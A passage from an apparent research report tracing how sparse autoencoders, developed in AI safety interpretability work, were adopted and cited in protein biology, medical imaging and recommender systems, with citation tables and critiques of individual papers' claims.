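The fifth paper, *GOLF* (2025), is about mutations in a gene linked to glaucoma. Walton, Tsui and colleagues trained a model called EVE on related proteins, and it classified 31 of 32 known mutations correctly. To explain its predictions, they searched the SAE that Adams and colleagues had trained on ESM-2 for features that could predict EVE's scores. Features linked to harmless mutations favoured water-repelling amino acids, which help hold this protein together.

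The abstract overstates the result when it presents these features as the ones EVE exploits. The experiment shows only that some features of ESM-2, a different model, correlate with EVE's scores, and two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

### How credit gets passed along

The nanobody paper shows how a method can reach a new group through an earlier adopter. Murakami and colleagues write that they used the same SAE architecture as Simon and Zou. Their code also builds on the InterPLM code, with only minor changes. One route from the safety research therefore runs:

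*Towards Monosemanticity* or Cunningham and colleagues (2023) → InterPLM (2024) → nanobody paper (2026)

The reference list of the nanobody paper contains part of this route and a shortcut:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Language-model research to InterPLM | Simon and Zou's text presents SAEs as an advance in mechanistic interpretability |
| InterPLM to nanobody paper | Reference, matching architecture and reused code |
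| *Towards Monosemanticity* to nanobody paper | Reference, in a sentence crediting a group at Anthropic with bringing SAEs to language models |
| Cunningham and colleagues to nanobody paper | None found |

Murakami and colleagues credit Anthropic for the idea and Simon and Zou for the working design, so only part of the credit passes through an intermediary. The reference-list check doesn't include InterPLM, so the evidence for the first link is how InterPLM's text introduces the method.

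Murakami and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* in one sentence of their introduction, as background. A database would record that citation but miss the larger influence on their method. Their nanobody SAE uses the ReLU encoder and L1 penalty that Anthropic's team had used in 2023, and its code came by way of InterPLM. If they had cut that sentence from the introduction, the direct link would have disappeared, but the method would have been the same.

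Kalra and colleagues cite none of the six origin works. They cite Goodfire's web page for the SAE and the Evo 2 preprint for the model. Goodfire, in turn, credits its techniques to two of its own publications on language models. One of these has "Frontier Model Alignment" in its title, so a reader can still find the connection to safety, but only by following the references two steps back.

The undercount could grow as a field matures. If 20 protein papers reuse InterPLM's code and only 5 also cite an origin work, a direct count misses the other 15. If those 15 then become the standard references for more specialised topics, later papers may not even cite InterPLM.

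However, counting every paper that cites InterPLM would overstate the use of SAEs, because some will cite it for its findings about proteins and never train or use an SAE. A database can list the papers within two citation steps of an origin work, but a person or a language model still has to check which of them use the method. The check also has to cover methods sections and data statements, because a paper may acknowledge trained SAEs or code there and leave them out of its references.

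### Six reference lists

The reference-list check for biology covers the five applications and Kendiukhov's paper. The last column shows which earlier SAE work on biological models each paper cites. Dashes again mean that the check found nothing, so the totals are minimums.

| Paper | Elhage 2022 | Conjecture 2022 | Cunningham 2023 | Bricken 2023 | Templeton 2024 | Gao 2024 | Earlier SAE work in biology |
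|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murakami and colleagues | – | – | – | yes | – | – | InterPLM, Adams, Gujral |
| Hou and colleagues | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | InterPLM, Adams, Gujral |
| Lindsey and colleagues | – | – | yes | – | – | – | Evo 2 |
| Kalra and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – | Evo 2, Goodfire |
| Walton and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | yes | InterPLM, Adams |
| Kendiukhov | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
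| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **3** | **5** |

Kendiukhov's paper is included as a contrast, and counting it raises every total for the origin works. Four of the other five papers cite at least one origin work. Even if the sample were random, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. The five papers cite an average of one origin work each, compared with about three in the language sample. All five cite earlier SAE work in biology, but only Kalra and colleagues do so in place of an origin work, so the sample contains one intermediary citation in the strict sense.

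When the applied papers cite the safety research, they tend to cite it for a general statement about SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues to explain what an SAE is, and they cite the Evo 2 preprint for the model whose feature they tested. Walton and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues and the 2013 k-sparse autoencoder paper for the principle that sparsity makes features readable, but they took their SAE from Adams and colleagues.

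Hou and colleagues are the most explicit about where the method came from. They write that earlier protein papers often took strategies directly from language models, and they present their new penalty as a way to adapt SAEs to biology. They also list InterPLM twice, as references 17 and 32.

None of these five papers gives AI safety as a reason for the work in its introduction. Their authors want to design better antibodies, find viruses in bacteria or judge whether a mutation will cause blindness. They work at universities, a medical school, the US National Library of Medicine, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and a biotechnology company. None of them lists an affiliation with an AI safety organisation.

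### The same work, described for two audiences

Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, also described the single-cell work in a forum post. In it, Kendiukhov credits the AI safety community with the tools, including SAEs, and says people developed them in large part because of concern about alignment. Kendiukhov also argues that biology is a good place to test the tools, because known pathways and laboratory experiments can show whether an interpretation is right. For text, there is often no comparable check.

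The paper covers the same experiments but leaves out this history. It introduces SAEs as a tool for resolving superposition and never says that safety researchers made them popular. The closest it comes is to say that SAEs have revealed features for "safety-relevant concepts" in language models, citing *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Yet it cites all six origin works, including Conjecture's interim report, which no other biology paper in the sample cites.

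Kendiukhov's paper has complete citations but omits the reason for the research. A biologist who reads only the paper could look up all six cited works without learning from the text what they have in common, which the post explains. A citation study would give the paper the highest possible score, even though its text doesn't contain the phrase "AI safety".

The paper has a full set of references, but it wrongly cites Gao and colleagues for scaling SAEs to "billions of features". Their largest SAE had 16 million.

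The list also includes none of the earlier SAE work on proteins or genomes. Kendiukhov writes that nobody had systematically applied SAEs to biological foundation models, but by March 2026 InterPLM had been in *Nature Methods* for months and Goodfire's work on Evo 2 was a year old. The claim would have been safer if limited to single-cell models.

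## Medical imaging: a small and recent literature

Medical imaging has foundation models, large networks that learn from many scans or tissue images and can then be used for many tasks. These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A simple classifier can often predict a disease from the embedding, but a doctor can't interpret those numbers. Researchers first applied SAEs to these models in July 2024, four months before InterPLM applied them to proteins.

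### Eighteen papers

Searches on 6 December 2026 found 18 papers that use an SAE to interpret a model for medical images.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology (tissue under a microscope) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays, radiology reports and medical chatbots that accept images | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Mammography | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CT and MRI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Images combined with laboratory data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
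| **All** | **2** | **6** | **10** | **18** |

Only two of the medical imaging papers have a confirmed conference venue. The first pathology paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and a revised version appeared at NeurIPS 2025. *Histoscope* is an ICML 2026 paper. Nearly all the rest are preprints.

The true number of papers is higher than 18, because the searches didn't cover the imaging journals or the proceedings of MICCAI, the main medical-imaging conference. They also missed CytoSAE, a paper on blood cells cited in *GeoSAE* (2026), a study of brain MRI. None of the 18 is about skin or the retina. The closest retinal paper, *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* (2026), studies the dimensions of the embedding rather than sparse autoencoder features.

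Sparse autoencoders in the older sense of the term also appear in medical imaging. *Sparse Autoencoder for Unsupervised Nucleus Detection and Representation in Histopathology Images* (2017) trained one directly on tissue images to find cell nuclei. *Detecting Vasodilation as Potential Diagnostic Biomarker in Breast Cancer* (2020) used one to compress measurements from thermal images of the breast.

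### The two papers of 2024

Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, studied PLUTO, a pathology model from their employer, PathAI. They first looked at its 384 embedding dimensions one at a time. Dimension 27 was polysemantic, with higher values for large cells, for cells that were not elongated and for purple backgrounds. They then trained an SAE with eight times as many features as PLUTO has embedding dimensions, using 665,090 images of breast, lung and prostate tissue. Some of its features corresponded to red blood cells, mucin, vertical fibres, blur and surgical ink.

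The features for blur and ink may be the most useful. Pathology models can pick up differences in staining or scanning instead of disease, and a readable feature lets researchers look for this. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) likewise found confounding factors in a mammography model, along with features that tended to match the marked regions.

The evidence for the pathology features was thin at first. Le and colleagues judged the features by looking at the images that activated them most. Their main numerical results, correlations of 0.51 to 0.91 with the size, shape, colour and orientation of cell nuclei, come from regressions on the original embedding, so they don't test the SAE. Another machine-learning model measured the nuclei. The NeurIPS 2025 version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, reports strong correlations between single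 SAE features and counts of cell types such as plasma cells.

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, used an SAE to write radiology reports. Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft, represents each image as 768 numbers. They used a single graphics processor to train an SAE with 49,152 features on these numbers. About 14 features were active on an average X-ray. For each feature, they took the ten X-rays that activated it most and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe what the radiologists' reports on them had in common. For a new X-ray, Claude combined the descriptions of the active features into a report.

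These reports were scored with several metrics. RadFact uses a language model to check each sentence against the radiologist's report, and CheXpert F1 checks whether the two reports mention the same findings from a list of 14.

| System | RadFact F1 | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the report of the most similar X-ray | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-based reports | 37.2 | 34.3 |
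| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

Abdulaal and colleagues highlight a lead of up to 52 percent over CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays. That figure comes from the last column, where copying an old report also beats CheXagent. The comparison with MAIRA-2, the best system at the time, is more informative. The SAE-based reports reached 82 percent of MAIRA-2's CheXpert score and 74 percent of its RadFact score, and the SAE-based system took much less computing power to train.

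A specialist radiologist also reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports by three systems. The SAE-based reports needed 7 percent fewer edits and had almost half the rate of clinically significant errors. One reader and 30 reports are too few for firm conclusions, and the radiologist judged the finished sentences, not the features behind them. To test features, the team trained an image generator on Rad-DINO's embeddings and changed the SAE features for a pacemaker and for an enlarged heart. The generated X-rays changed as expected, which is good evidence for these two of the SAE's 49,152 features.

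### Organs in CT and MRI

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) asked whether this would work without written reports. They trained SAEs on embeddings from a medical model, BiomedParse, and a general-purpose one, DINOv3, for 909,873 CT and MRI images. They used Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange features in nested groups and train each group to reconstruct the embedding on its own. Features in the smallest group therefore tend to be broad, and those added in larger groups tend to be more specific.

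They checked the features against organ labels. For the ten images that activate a feature most, coherence *C* measures how similar the sets of visible organs are, and specificity *S* is higher if the labels concentrate on few organs. The score is

$$M = C \times S, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 121}$$

where *H* is the entropy of the organ labels and 121 is the number of possible organs. If all ten images show only the liver, *C* and *S* are both 1 and so is the score. If all ten show the same ten organs, *C* is still 1, but *S* falls to 1 − ln 10 / ln 121, or 0.52. A feature for one exact level of the abdomen, where many organs are visible, can't score well however consistent it is.

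Wesp and colleagues trained 32 SAEs per model and averaged the score over each SAE's ten best features. The averages ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, and from 0.038 to 0.202 for BiomedParse with random weights. They conclude that the random model scores well below both trained ones. This holds for DINOv3, but the ranges for the two versions of BiomedParse overlap.

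The paper's headline figure is that ten features recover 87.8 percent of BiomedParse's performance at recognising anatomy. The paper gets this by dividing one AUROC by another, which inflates the result because chance is 0.5, not 0. The full embedding scores 0.907, so random guessing would "recover" 55 percent. The ten features recover about 73 percent of the above-chance performance, which is still a lot for ten numbers out of 1,536.

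No clinician checked the features. The medical model MedGemma described each of the 100 highest-scoring features from DINOv3 and from BiomedParse, and a second copy of MedGemma had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features, while guessing would give about 20 for each model. The wrong options were descriptions of other features chosen at random, so telling a knee from a chest would often be enough. The scans also show no disease, so the experiment shows only that SAEs can find organs and viewing angles, which radiologists can already identify without help.

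The general-purpose model did better than the medical one here. In the revised pathology paper, however, a model trained on ordinary photographs lacked the cell-type features. The difference may be because an organ's outline looks more like the objects in photographs than a plasma cell does, but nobody has tested this.

*Histoscope* reports the most direct check by clinicians. In a blinded test, two pathologists judged whether the images for each feature showed a single concept. They said yes for all 50 features that the software had labelled monosemantic and for 32 of the 38 it had labelled polysemantic. The software tested for features that pick out one diagnosis, but many features represented tissue patterns that occur in several. Scores based on existing labels, including the organ score, can therefore reject features that an expert would find meaningful.

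### Eleven reference lists

Of the 18 papers, 11 cite at least one origin work. The reference lists of the other seven were not checked, so those papers may cite the safety research too. As with the vision sample, the 11 papers show which works are cited but can't be used to estimate how often medical papers cite them.

In pathology, *EXPOSE* (2026) looks for features that hold up across different sources of images, *SCALE* (2026) explains predictions about cancer by changing SAE concepts, and *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares models by their features. *CXR-LanIC* (2025) is a chest X-ray classifier. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) and *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) examine or steer models that answer in text. *PSF-Med* (2026) studies why such models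 change their answer when someone rewords the question.

As in the earlier tables, the totals are minimums.

| Paper | Elhage 2022 | Conjecture 2022 | Cunningham 2023 | Bricken 2023 | Templeton 2024 | Gao 2024 | Earlier medical SAE work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Abdulaal and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – | Le |
| *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* | – | – | – | – | – | yes | Le |
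| *CXR-LanIC* | – | – | yes | – | – | – | Abdulaal |
| *PSF-Med* | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Wesp and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | – | – | Abdulaal |
| *GeoSAE* | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | Abdulaal, CytoSAE |
| *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| *EXPOSE* | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | Le, Kim |
| *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
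| *SCALE* | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **3** | **0** | **10** | **6** | **3** | **4** | **6** |

*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents an atlas of tissue concepts built from more than 120 million image patches across 32 cancer types.

The two 2024 papers adopted SAEs from language-model research. Le and colleagues present their work as the first use of similar methods in medical imaging. Abdulaal and colleagues describe the "baseline" SAE from *Towards Monosemanticity* and then modify it. They also cite two LessWrong posts about SAEs for image models, one of them by Hugo Fry, an independent researcher and co-author of their paper.

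By 2026, medical imaging studies could build on earlier SAE work in their own field. Wesp and colleagues explain SAEs by reference to language models, then present their study as an extension of the chest X-ray work to other scans and models. *PSF-Med* borrows more directly from language-model research by applying an existing SAE from the Gemma Scope series to MedGemma.

Errors and inconsistent titles in some of these reference lists will make citations hard for databases to match. Abdulaal and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition* under the title of a different Anthropic paper, with "Toy model" added. They also list *Scaling Monosemanticity* twice, once under the wrong authors and once under "Sonnet Templeton" instead of Adly Templeton. The pathology paper has had three titles, and three later papers each cite a different one. Abdulaal and colleagues use the title of the 2024 preprint.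 *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* uses the workshop version's title, *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*. *EXPOSE* uses the title of the 2025 revision.

### Two meanings of "safety"

Papers that contain both "sparse autoencoder" and "safety" may be about different problems. A doctor who calls a model unsafe usually means it could harm a patient, for example by recommending a drug despite an allergy. In pathology, safe use can mean that a prediction depends on the tissue and not on a fold in the slide. AI safety researchers who call a model unsafe often mean that it might deceive people or pursue goals of its own. An SAE could help with all of these problems.

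Searching for the full phrase "AI safety" removes most references to patients but causes other errors. In Le and colleagues' paper, the phrase appears only in the titles of two cited works, so a full-text search would wrongly count the paper as concerned with AI safety. *The Geometry of Concepts* does discuss AI safety, including deceptive models, but it is about language models. It is in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical literature, so a count that treats everything there as medicine would misclassify it. A search for medical terms could also wrongly include *Model Medicine* (2026), whose "Neural MRI" is a tool for inspecting AI models.

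"Alignment" is as ambiguous here as in the other fields. Wesp and colleagues use "misalignment" for the gap between a model's embedding and the concepts doctors reason with. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses "alignment" for a correspondence between different kinds of data. Wesp and colleagues and the two teams of 2024 write about overworked radiology departments, misleading artefacts and doctors who have to justify their decisions. None of them gives AI safety as a reason for their work in the main text of their papers.

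Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) introduce SAEs to clinicians in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a journal article from May. It also isn't among the 18, because it is about medical language models. They recommend SAEs for auditing a model, not for proving that its advice is correct. They also warn that doctors may name the same feature differently. If a feature responds to chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a raised troponin level, one doctor might call it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina".

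Metzger and colleagues credit Cunningham and Gao for the method. They explain superposition without citing Elhage, and they cite none of Anthropic's three origin works, although they mention that researchers have begun to map the inside of Claude. In the PubMed Central copy, the reference for that statement is a clinical trial of how language models affect doctors' diagnoses, and the reference for a remark about saving time on patient charts is Olshausen and Field's work on the visual cortex, so the references are probably misnumbered.

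## Recommender systems: the vocabulary travels into a commercial field

A recommender system learns a vector for each user and each item from records of what users watched, played or bought. It recommends the items whose vectors best match the user's. An SAE can split these vectors into features, just as it splits a language model's activations. Researchers have used the features to explain and change recommendations, save memory and identify groups of customers.

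### Explaining recommendations, then changing them

The earliest paper found is a November 2024 preprint by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, on a method called RecSAE. The team, from Tsinghua University and Quan Cheng Laboratory, trained top-k SAEs on the user vectors of existing recommenders. A language model then described each feature from the items linked to it. In the current version, human experts gave these descriptions an average relevance score of 3.89 out of 4. Later papers still cite the preprint under its earlier title, *Interpret the Internal States of Recommendation Model with Sparse Autoencoder*.

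In July 2025 Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues at Sber AI Lab and HSE University in Moscow posted *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, a preprint on recommenders that predict a user's next film much as a language model predicts the next token. They compared SAE features with film genres. The best feature for horror had a correlation of 0.71 with the genre, and the average over 19 genres was 0.44. Other features responded to *Star Wars* films, Japanese anime or films from the 1980s. When the team raised the science-fiction feature far enough, one user's recommendations all became science fiction.

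Two of their results weaken the case for the SAE. A simple classifier trained on the genre labels found directions with an average correlation of 0.7, and these steered recommendations about as well, so a company that already has genre labels doesn't need an SAE to control genre. The SAE was also barely sparse, with an average of 102 features active for a vector of only 64 numbers.

Control became the main aim in January 2026 with *From Knots to Knobs*, a preprint by Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) at the company Recombee and two universities in Prague. They treat each feature as a knob that a user or editor can turn. They scale a user's feature activations to add up to 1, reduce them all by, for example, 15 percent, and add 0.15 to the chosen feature. For a user who liked classic Hollywood films, turning up "love story" brought in *Titanic* but also *Casablanca*, so the recommendations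 still reflected the user's taste.

With 32 active features, one recommender kept 95 percent of its original score on a standard accuracy measure. In another recommender, boosting the feature that best represented a tag failed completely. Spišák and colleagues conclude that the RecSAE paper was too optimistic about using SAEs with any recommender.

They also call their paper the first to apply this approach to collaborative filtering, which recommends items based only on users' past behaviour. This is doubtful, because Arviv and colleagues had posted *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) two months earlier. That paper found features for genre, popularity and trends in two common recommenders, and later appeared at AAAI 2026, a general AI conference.

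Spišák and colleagues left the venue line of their template unchanged, so the first page of their 2026 preprint lists a 2017 conference in Washington. A program that reads venues from first pages would assign the preprint to that conference.

### Fewer hits, more obscure films

Recommenders tend to favour items that are already popular. At RecSys 2025, the field's main conference, Ahmadov and Mansoury of Delft University of Technology presented PopSteer, a method for reducing this bias. In *Opening the Black Box* (2025), they trained an SAE on the user vectors of a transformer recommender, using the top-k rule from Gao and colleagues.

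To find the features linked to popularity, they made two artificial copies of every user's history. In one they replaced each item with a random popular item, and in the other with a random unpopular one. They then compared each feature's activations on the two sets:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{pop}} - \mu_{\text{unpop}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{pop}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{unpop}}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's mean activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, then $d$ is 2, so the feature leans towards popular items. PopSteer lowers the activations of such features and raises those of features with a negative $d$. The size of the change depends on $d$ and on a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher sets. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the absolute values of $d$ range from 0 to 4. PopSteer then lowers this feature's activation by 1.5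 × 2/4 = 0.75 standard deviations, for example from 2 to 1.25.

The table gives results for a dataset of a million film ratings. As a control, Ahmadov and Mansoury added random noise to the features. The Gini index is 0 if the system recommends all items equally often, so a lower value is fairer.

| Change to the SAE features | Accuracy (nDCG@10) | Share of recommendations from unpopular items | Gini index |
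|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.492 | 0.749 |
| PopSteer, 1,024 features | 0.117 | 0.507 | 0.747 |
| Noise, 1,024 features | 0.112 | 0.533 | 0.739 |
| PopSteer, all 4,096 features | 0.111 | 0.624 | 0.668 |
| Noise, all 4,096 features | 0.111 | 0.549 | 0.739 |

With all features adjusted, PopSteer was much fairer than noise at the same accuracy. With 1,024 features, noise was slightly fairer but less accurate, so the paper's claim that PopSteer is consistently fairer than noise is too strong.

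The SAE may also matter less than it seems. As the formula is written, PopSteer shifts each feature by the same amount for every user. Because the decoder is linear, this adds the same vector to every user's reconstruction. In a recommender that scores items by the dot product of user and item vectors, each item's score then changes by the same amount for every user. Subtracting the average user vector for the popular histories from the average for the unpopular ones would probably give a similar vector without an SAE, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

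### Sparsity as a way to save memory

*The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025), also at RecSys 2025, uses an SAE without trying to explain anything. The team comes from the same company, Recombee, and the same universities as the team behind the knobs. Recombee runs recommenders for other businesses, some with about 100 million items. If each item has a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, the vectors for 100 million items take up 307 gigabytes.

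Their method, CompresSAE, converts each vector into 4,096 features, only 32 of which are nonzero. The system stores just those 32, using 4 bytes for each value and 4 for its position. Each item therefore takes 256 bytes instead of 3,072, a twelfth of the original size. Comparing two items is also quick, because only features active in both contribute to the result.

Unlike SAEs used for interpretation, this SAE keeps the features with the largest absolute values, so a feature can be negative. It also differs in its training loss, which depends only on the direction of the vector because the search for similar items compares directions. Training uses two values of $k$ at once (32 and 128), an idea from Gao and colleagues that helps to prevent dead features.

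Recombee tested the method on a media company's live service, with about 8.5 million users per version. SBERT and Nomic are language models that turn an item's description into a vector.

| Item vectors | Size for 100 million items | Clicks per recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 204.8 GB | baseline |
| Nomic, full length | 307.2 GB | +4.86% |
| Nomic, shortened to 64 numbers | 25.6 GB | +1.89% |
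| Nomic, with CompresSAE | 25.6 GB | +3.44% |

CompresSAE thus kept most of the benefit of the longer vectors and clearly beat the usual way of shortening them. This is stronger evidence of practical value than most SAE papers offer, but it doesn't show whether the features are readable. The paper would also complicate a count of interpretability papers. Because its SAE takes its input from another model, it would probably pass the screening test suggested earlier for separating those papers from older uses of sparse autoencoders.

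Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) train a recommender without an SAE in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, a later paper from the same circle at the Web Conference. The item vectors become sparse during training, so no second model is needed to compress or interpret them. On a collection of book ratings, sparse vectors of 1,024 bytes scored 0.491 for accuracy, against 0.489 for ordinary vectors of 13,000 bytes. Ordinary vectors compressed to 1,024 bytes with an SAE scored 0.436.

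This paper, which is outside the reference-list sample, cites one origin work, by Gao and colleagues, and cites it only once, for "dead latents". By contrast, Ahmadov and Mansoury took a working part of PopSteer from the same work.

Sparse item vectors are now a research topic of their own. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, RecSys 2026) uses them to recommend new items that nobody has bought or watched yet. The sparse vectors beat dense ones of comparable storage size by 16.6 to 75.5 percent on an accuracy measure. Meehan and Pauwels, who work at Queen Mary University of London, build on both of the Recombee papers about saving memory.

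Recommender researchers can also reach SAEs through work on search engines. SPLADE, which Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant published in 2021, represents a text as a short list of weighted words, including related words that the text doesn't contain. The search engine can then keep a list of documents for each word, like the index of a book. Vančura and colleagues present SPLADE as a precedent for using sparse vectors in recommenders. An SAE could supply a similar index with learned features in place of words. Other search researchers use SAEs for explanation. One example is *Interpret and control dense retrieval with sparse latent features*, which Kang, Wang and Xiong presented at an ACL conference in 2025.

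### A gender axis and types of customer

Two papers from 2026 borrow more of the language of interpretability. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026), a preprint from Tel Aviv University, studied products from Amazon's fashion section. The recommender gave each item a vector of 20 numbers, and a Matryoshka SAE turned these into 50 features.

Six features responded mainly to women's clothing and shoes. Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53 to 54 percent, and halving them lowered it to 52 percent. The paper calls this causal validation of a "gender-sensitive latent axis". But the test covered only 50 users with 50 recommendations each, so one percentage point is about 25 products. The paper also doesn't compare the effect with that of changing six random features.

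They measured monosemanticity with an adapted version of Pach and colleagues' score and tuned their SAE to maximize its average. On images, Klotz and colleagues found that this average barely differs between trained and untrained SAEs. The adapted score also depends on whether a feature's items have similar vectors in the recommender, which is not the same as whether they share a concept. One of the six women's clothing features scored among the lowest of all features.

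*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon, NeurIPS 2026) borrows the theory of superposition to argue that a user's vector is a weighted sum of vectors for a few types of behaviour. Suppose 70 percent of a customer's purchases are typical of dog owners and 30 percent of new parents. If the customer's vector is the average of the vectors of the products bought, it will be roughly 0.7 times the typical dog-owner vector plus 0.3 times the typical new-parent vector. Finding these typical vectors is the kind of problem SAEs are meant to solve.

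For averaged vectors, this follows from arithmetic if customers really are mixtures of a few types. For vectors from a transformer, Kozaczuk and colleagues rely on the superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues, and test the result. They invented 75 types of customer and had Claude write purchase histories for about 100,000 people. The SAE recovered 73 of the 75 types (97 percent) from a transformer trained on these histories. Among older statistical methods, independent component analysis recovered 59 percent and K-means clustering recovered 52 percent.

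The advantage was less consistent on real data. For film ratings, K-means picked out groups of users about as well as the SAE, although the SAE's features overlapped less. The SAE did better on Amazon purchases, where it found 5.3 times as many people who had recently had a child or moved house as random selection would. The best older method found 4.75 times as many.

The meaning of "superposition" also shifts. Elhage and colleagues used it for a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. Kozaczuk and colleagues also apply it where there are fewer types than dimensions, because types such as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista" have similar vectors. These vectors overlap because the shopping habits are similar, and they would overlap even with more than enough dimensions for every type.

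The purpose has changed even more. Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of features as a safety check, while Kozaczuk and colleagues use theirs to find customers who match a plain-language description. They warn that this makes it easier to infer sensitive facts about people, but add that a company could use the same list to find and remove sensitive features.

### An algorithm, a word or a claim

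The reference-list check covers six of these papers and leaves out RecSAE and the paper by Arviv and colleagues. As before, the totals are minimums.

| Paper | Elhage 2022 | Conjecture 2022 | Cunningham 2023 | Bricken 2023 | Templeton 2024 | Gao 2024 | Earlier SAE work on recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasalický and colleagues | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | RecSAE, PopSteer, CompresSAE |
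| Ahmadov and Mansoury | – | – | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Spišák and colleagues | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | RecSAE |
| Alfasi and colleagues | – | – | – | – | yes | – | Arviv |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | Klenitskiy, Spišák |
| **Total** | **2** | **1** | **4** | **5** | **4** | **5** | **4** |

All six recommender papers cite at least one origin work, rather than citing only an earlier recommender paper. The six came from leads and a few searches, and two of them have three authors in common. Even if the sample were random, this result would be consistent with a true share as low as 54 percent.

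The next table shows which algorithms each paper takes from the origin works, and whether it takes the word "monosemantic" and the claim that vectors hold concepts in superposition. An algorithm here means a part of the SAE, its training or the procedure for describing its features.

| Paper | Algorithm | Word | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasalický and colleagues | Training with two values of *k*, from Gao | – | – |
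| Klenitskiy and colleagues | ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, credited partly to Conjecture | yes | – |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury | Top-k rule and a loss against dead features, from Gao | yes, about language models | – |
| Spišák and colleagues | ReLU SAE from Bricken, a detail of the top-k version from Gao | yes | – |
| Alfasi and colleagues | – | yes, in the title | in passing |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues | Automatic descriptions of features, from Bricken and Cunningham | yes | main argument |

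Algorithms and the word each appear in five papers, and the claim in only two. An algorithm is the easiest of the three to verify, since a reader can compare the methods step by step. The word is weak evidence of influence. Alfasi and colleagues use it in their title, but they take their nested SAE from a 2025 paper on Matryoshka SAEs. They credit sparse autoencoders in general to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, which use the term in its older sense. The only origin work they cite is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which they date to 2025.

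The claim about superposition changes most as it spreads. Alfasi and colleagues define superposition as single neurons taking part in several unrelated concepts, but that is polysemanticity. Deng and colleagues made nearly the same mistake in their paper on language features. Klenitskiy and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition* as an early experiment on small transformers, although its main experiments used much simpler networks.

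Kozaczuk and colleagues also cite SAE papers on tissue samples, blood cells and chest X-rays, so some citations now directly connect the fields that adopted SAEs. But they do not mention RecSAE, and they describe the papers by Klenitskiy and Spišák as "concurrent", although Klenitskiy's had been public for over a year.

None of the six papers' introductions gives AI safety as a reason for the work. They discuss fairness, user trust, memory use and control over recommendations. Spišák and colleagues do cite a review called *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, but only as a source on the progress of interpretability research.

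## What the five fields have in common, and where they differ

Almost all the papers in the five reference-list samples cite the safety research behind SAEs, but none of the papers checked for a motive gives AI safety as a reason for the work. The citations were guaranteed in vision and medical imaging, because those samples include only papers already known to cite an origin work.

| Field | Papers | Cite an origin work | 95% interval for the true share | Most-cited origin work | Intermediary citations | AI safety as a motive |
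|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 8 | 8 | 63–100% | Cunningham (7) | 0 | 0 of 2 checked |
| Vision | 8 | 8, by selection | – | Cunningham, Gao (7 each) | – | 0 of 4 checked |
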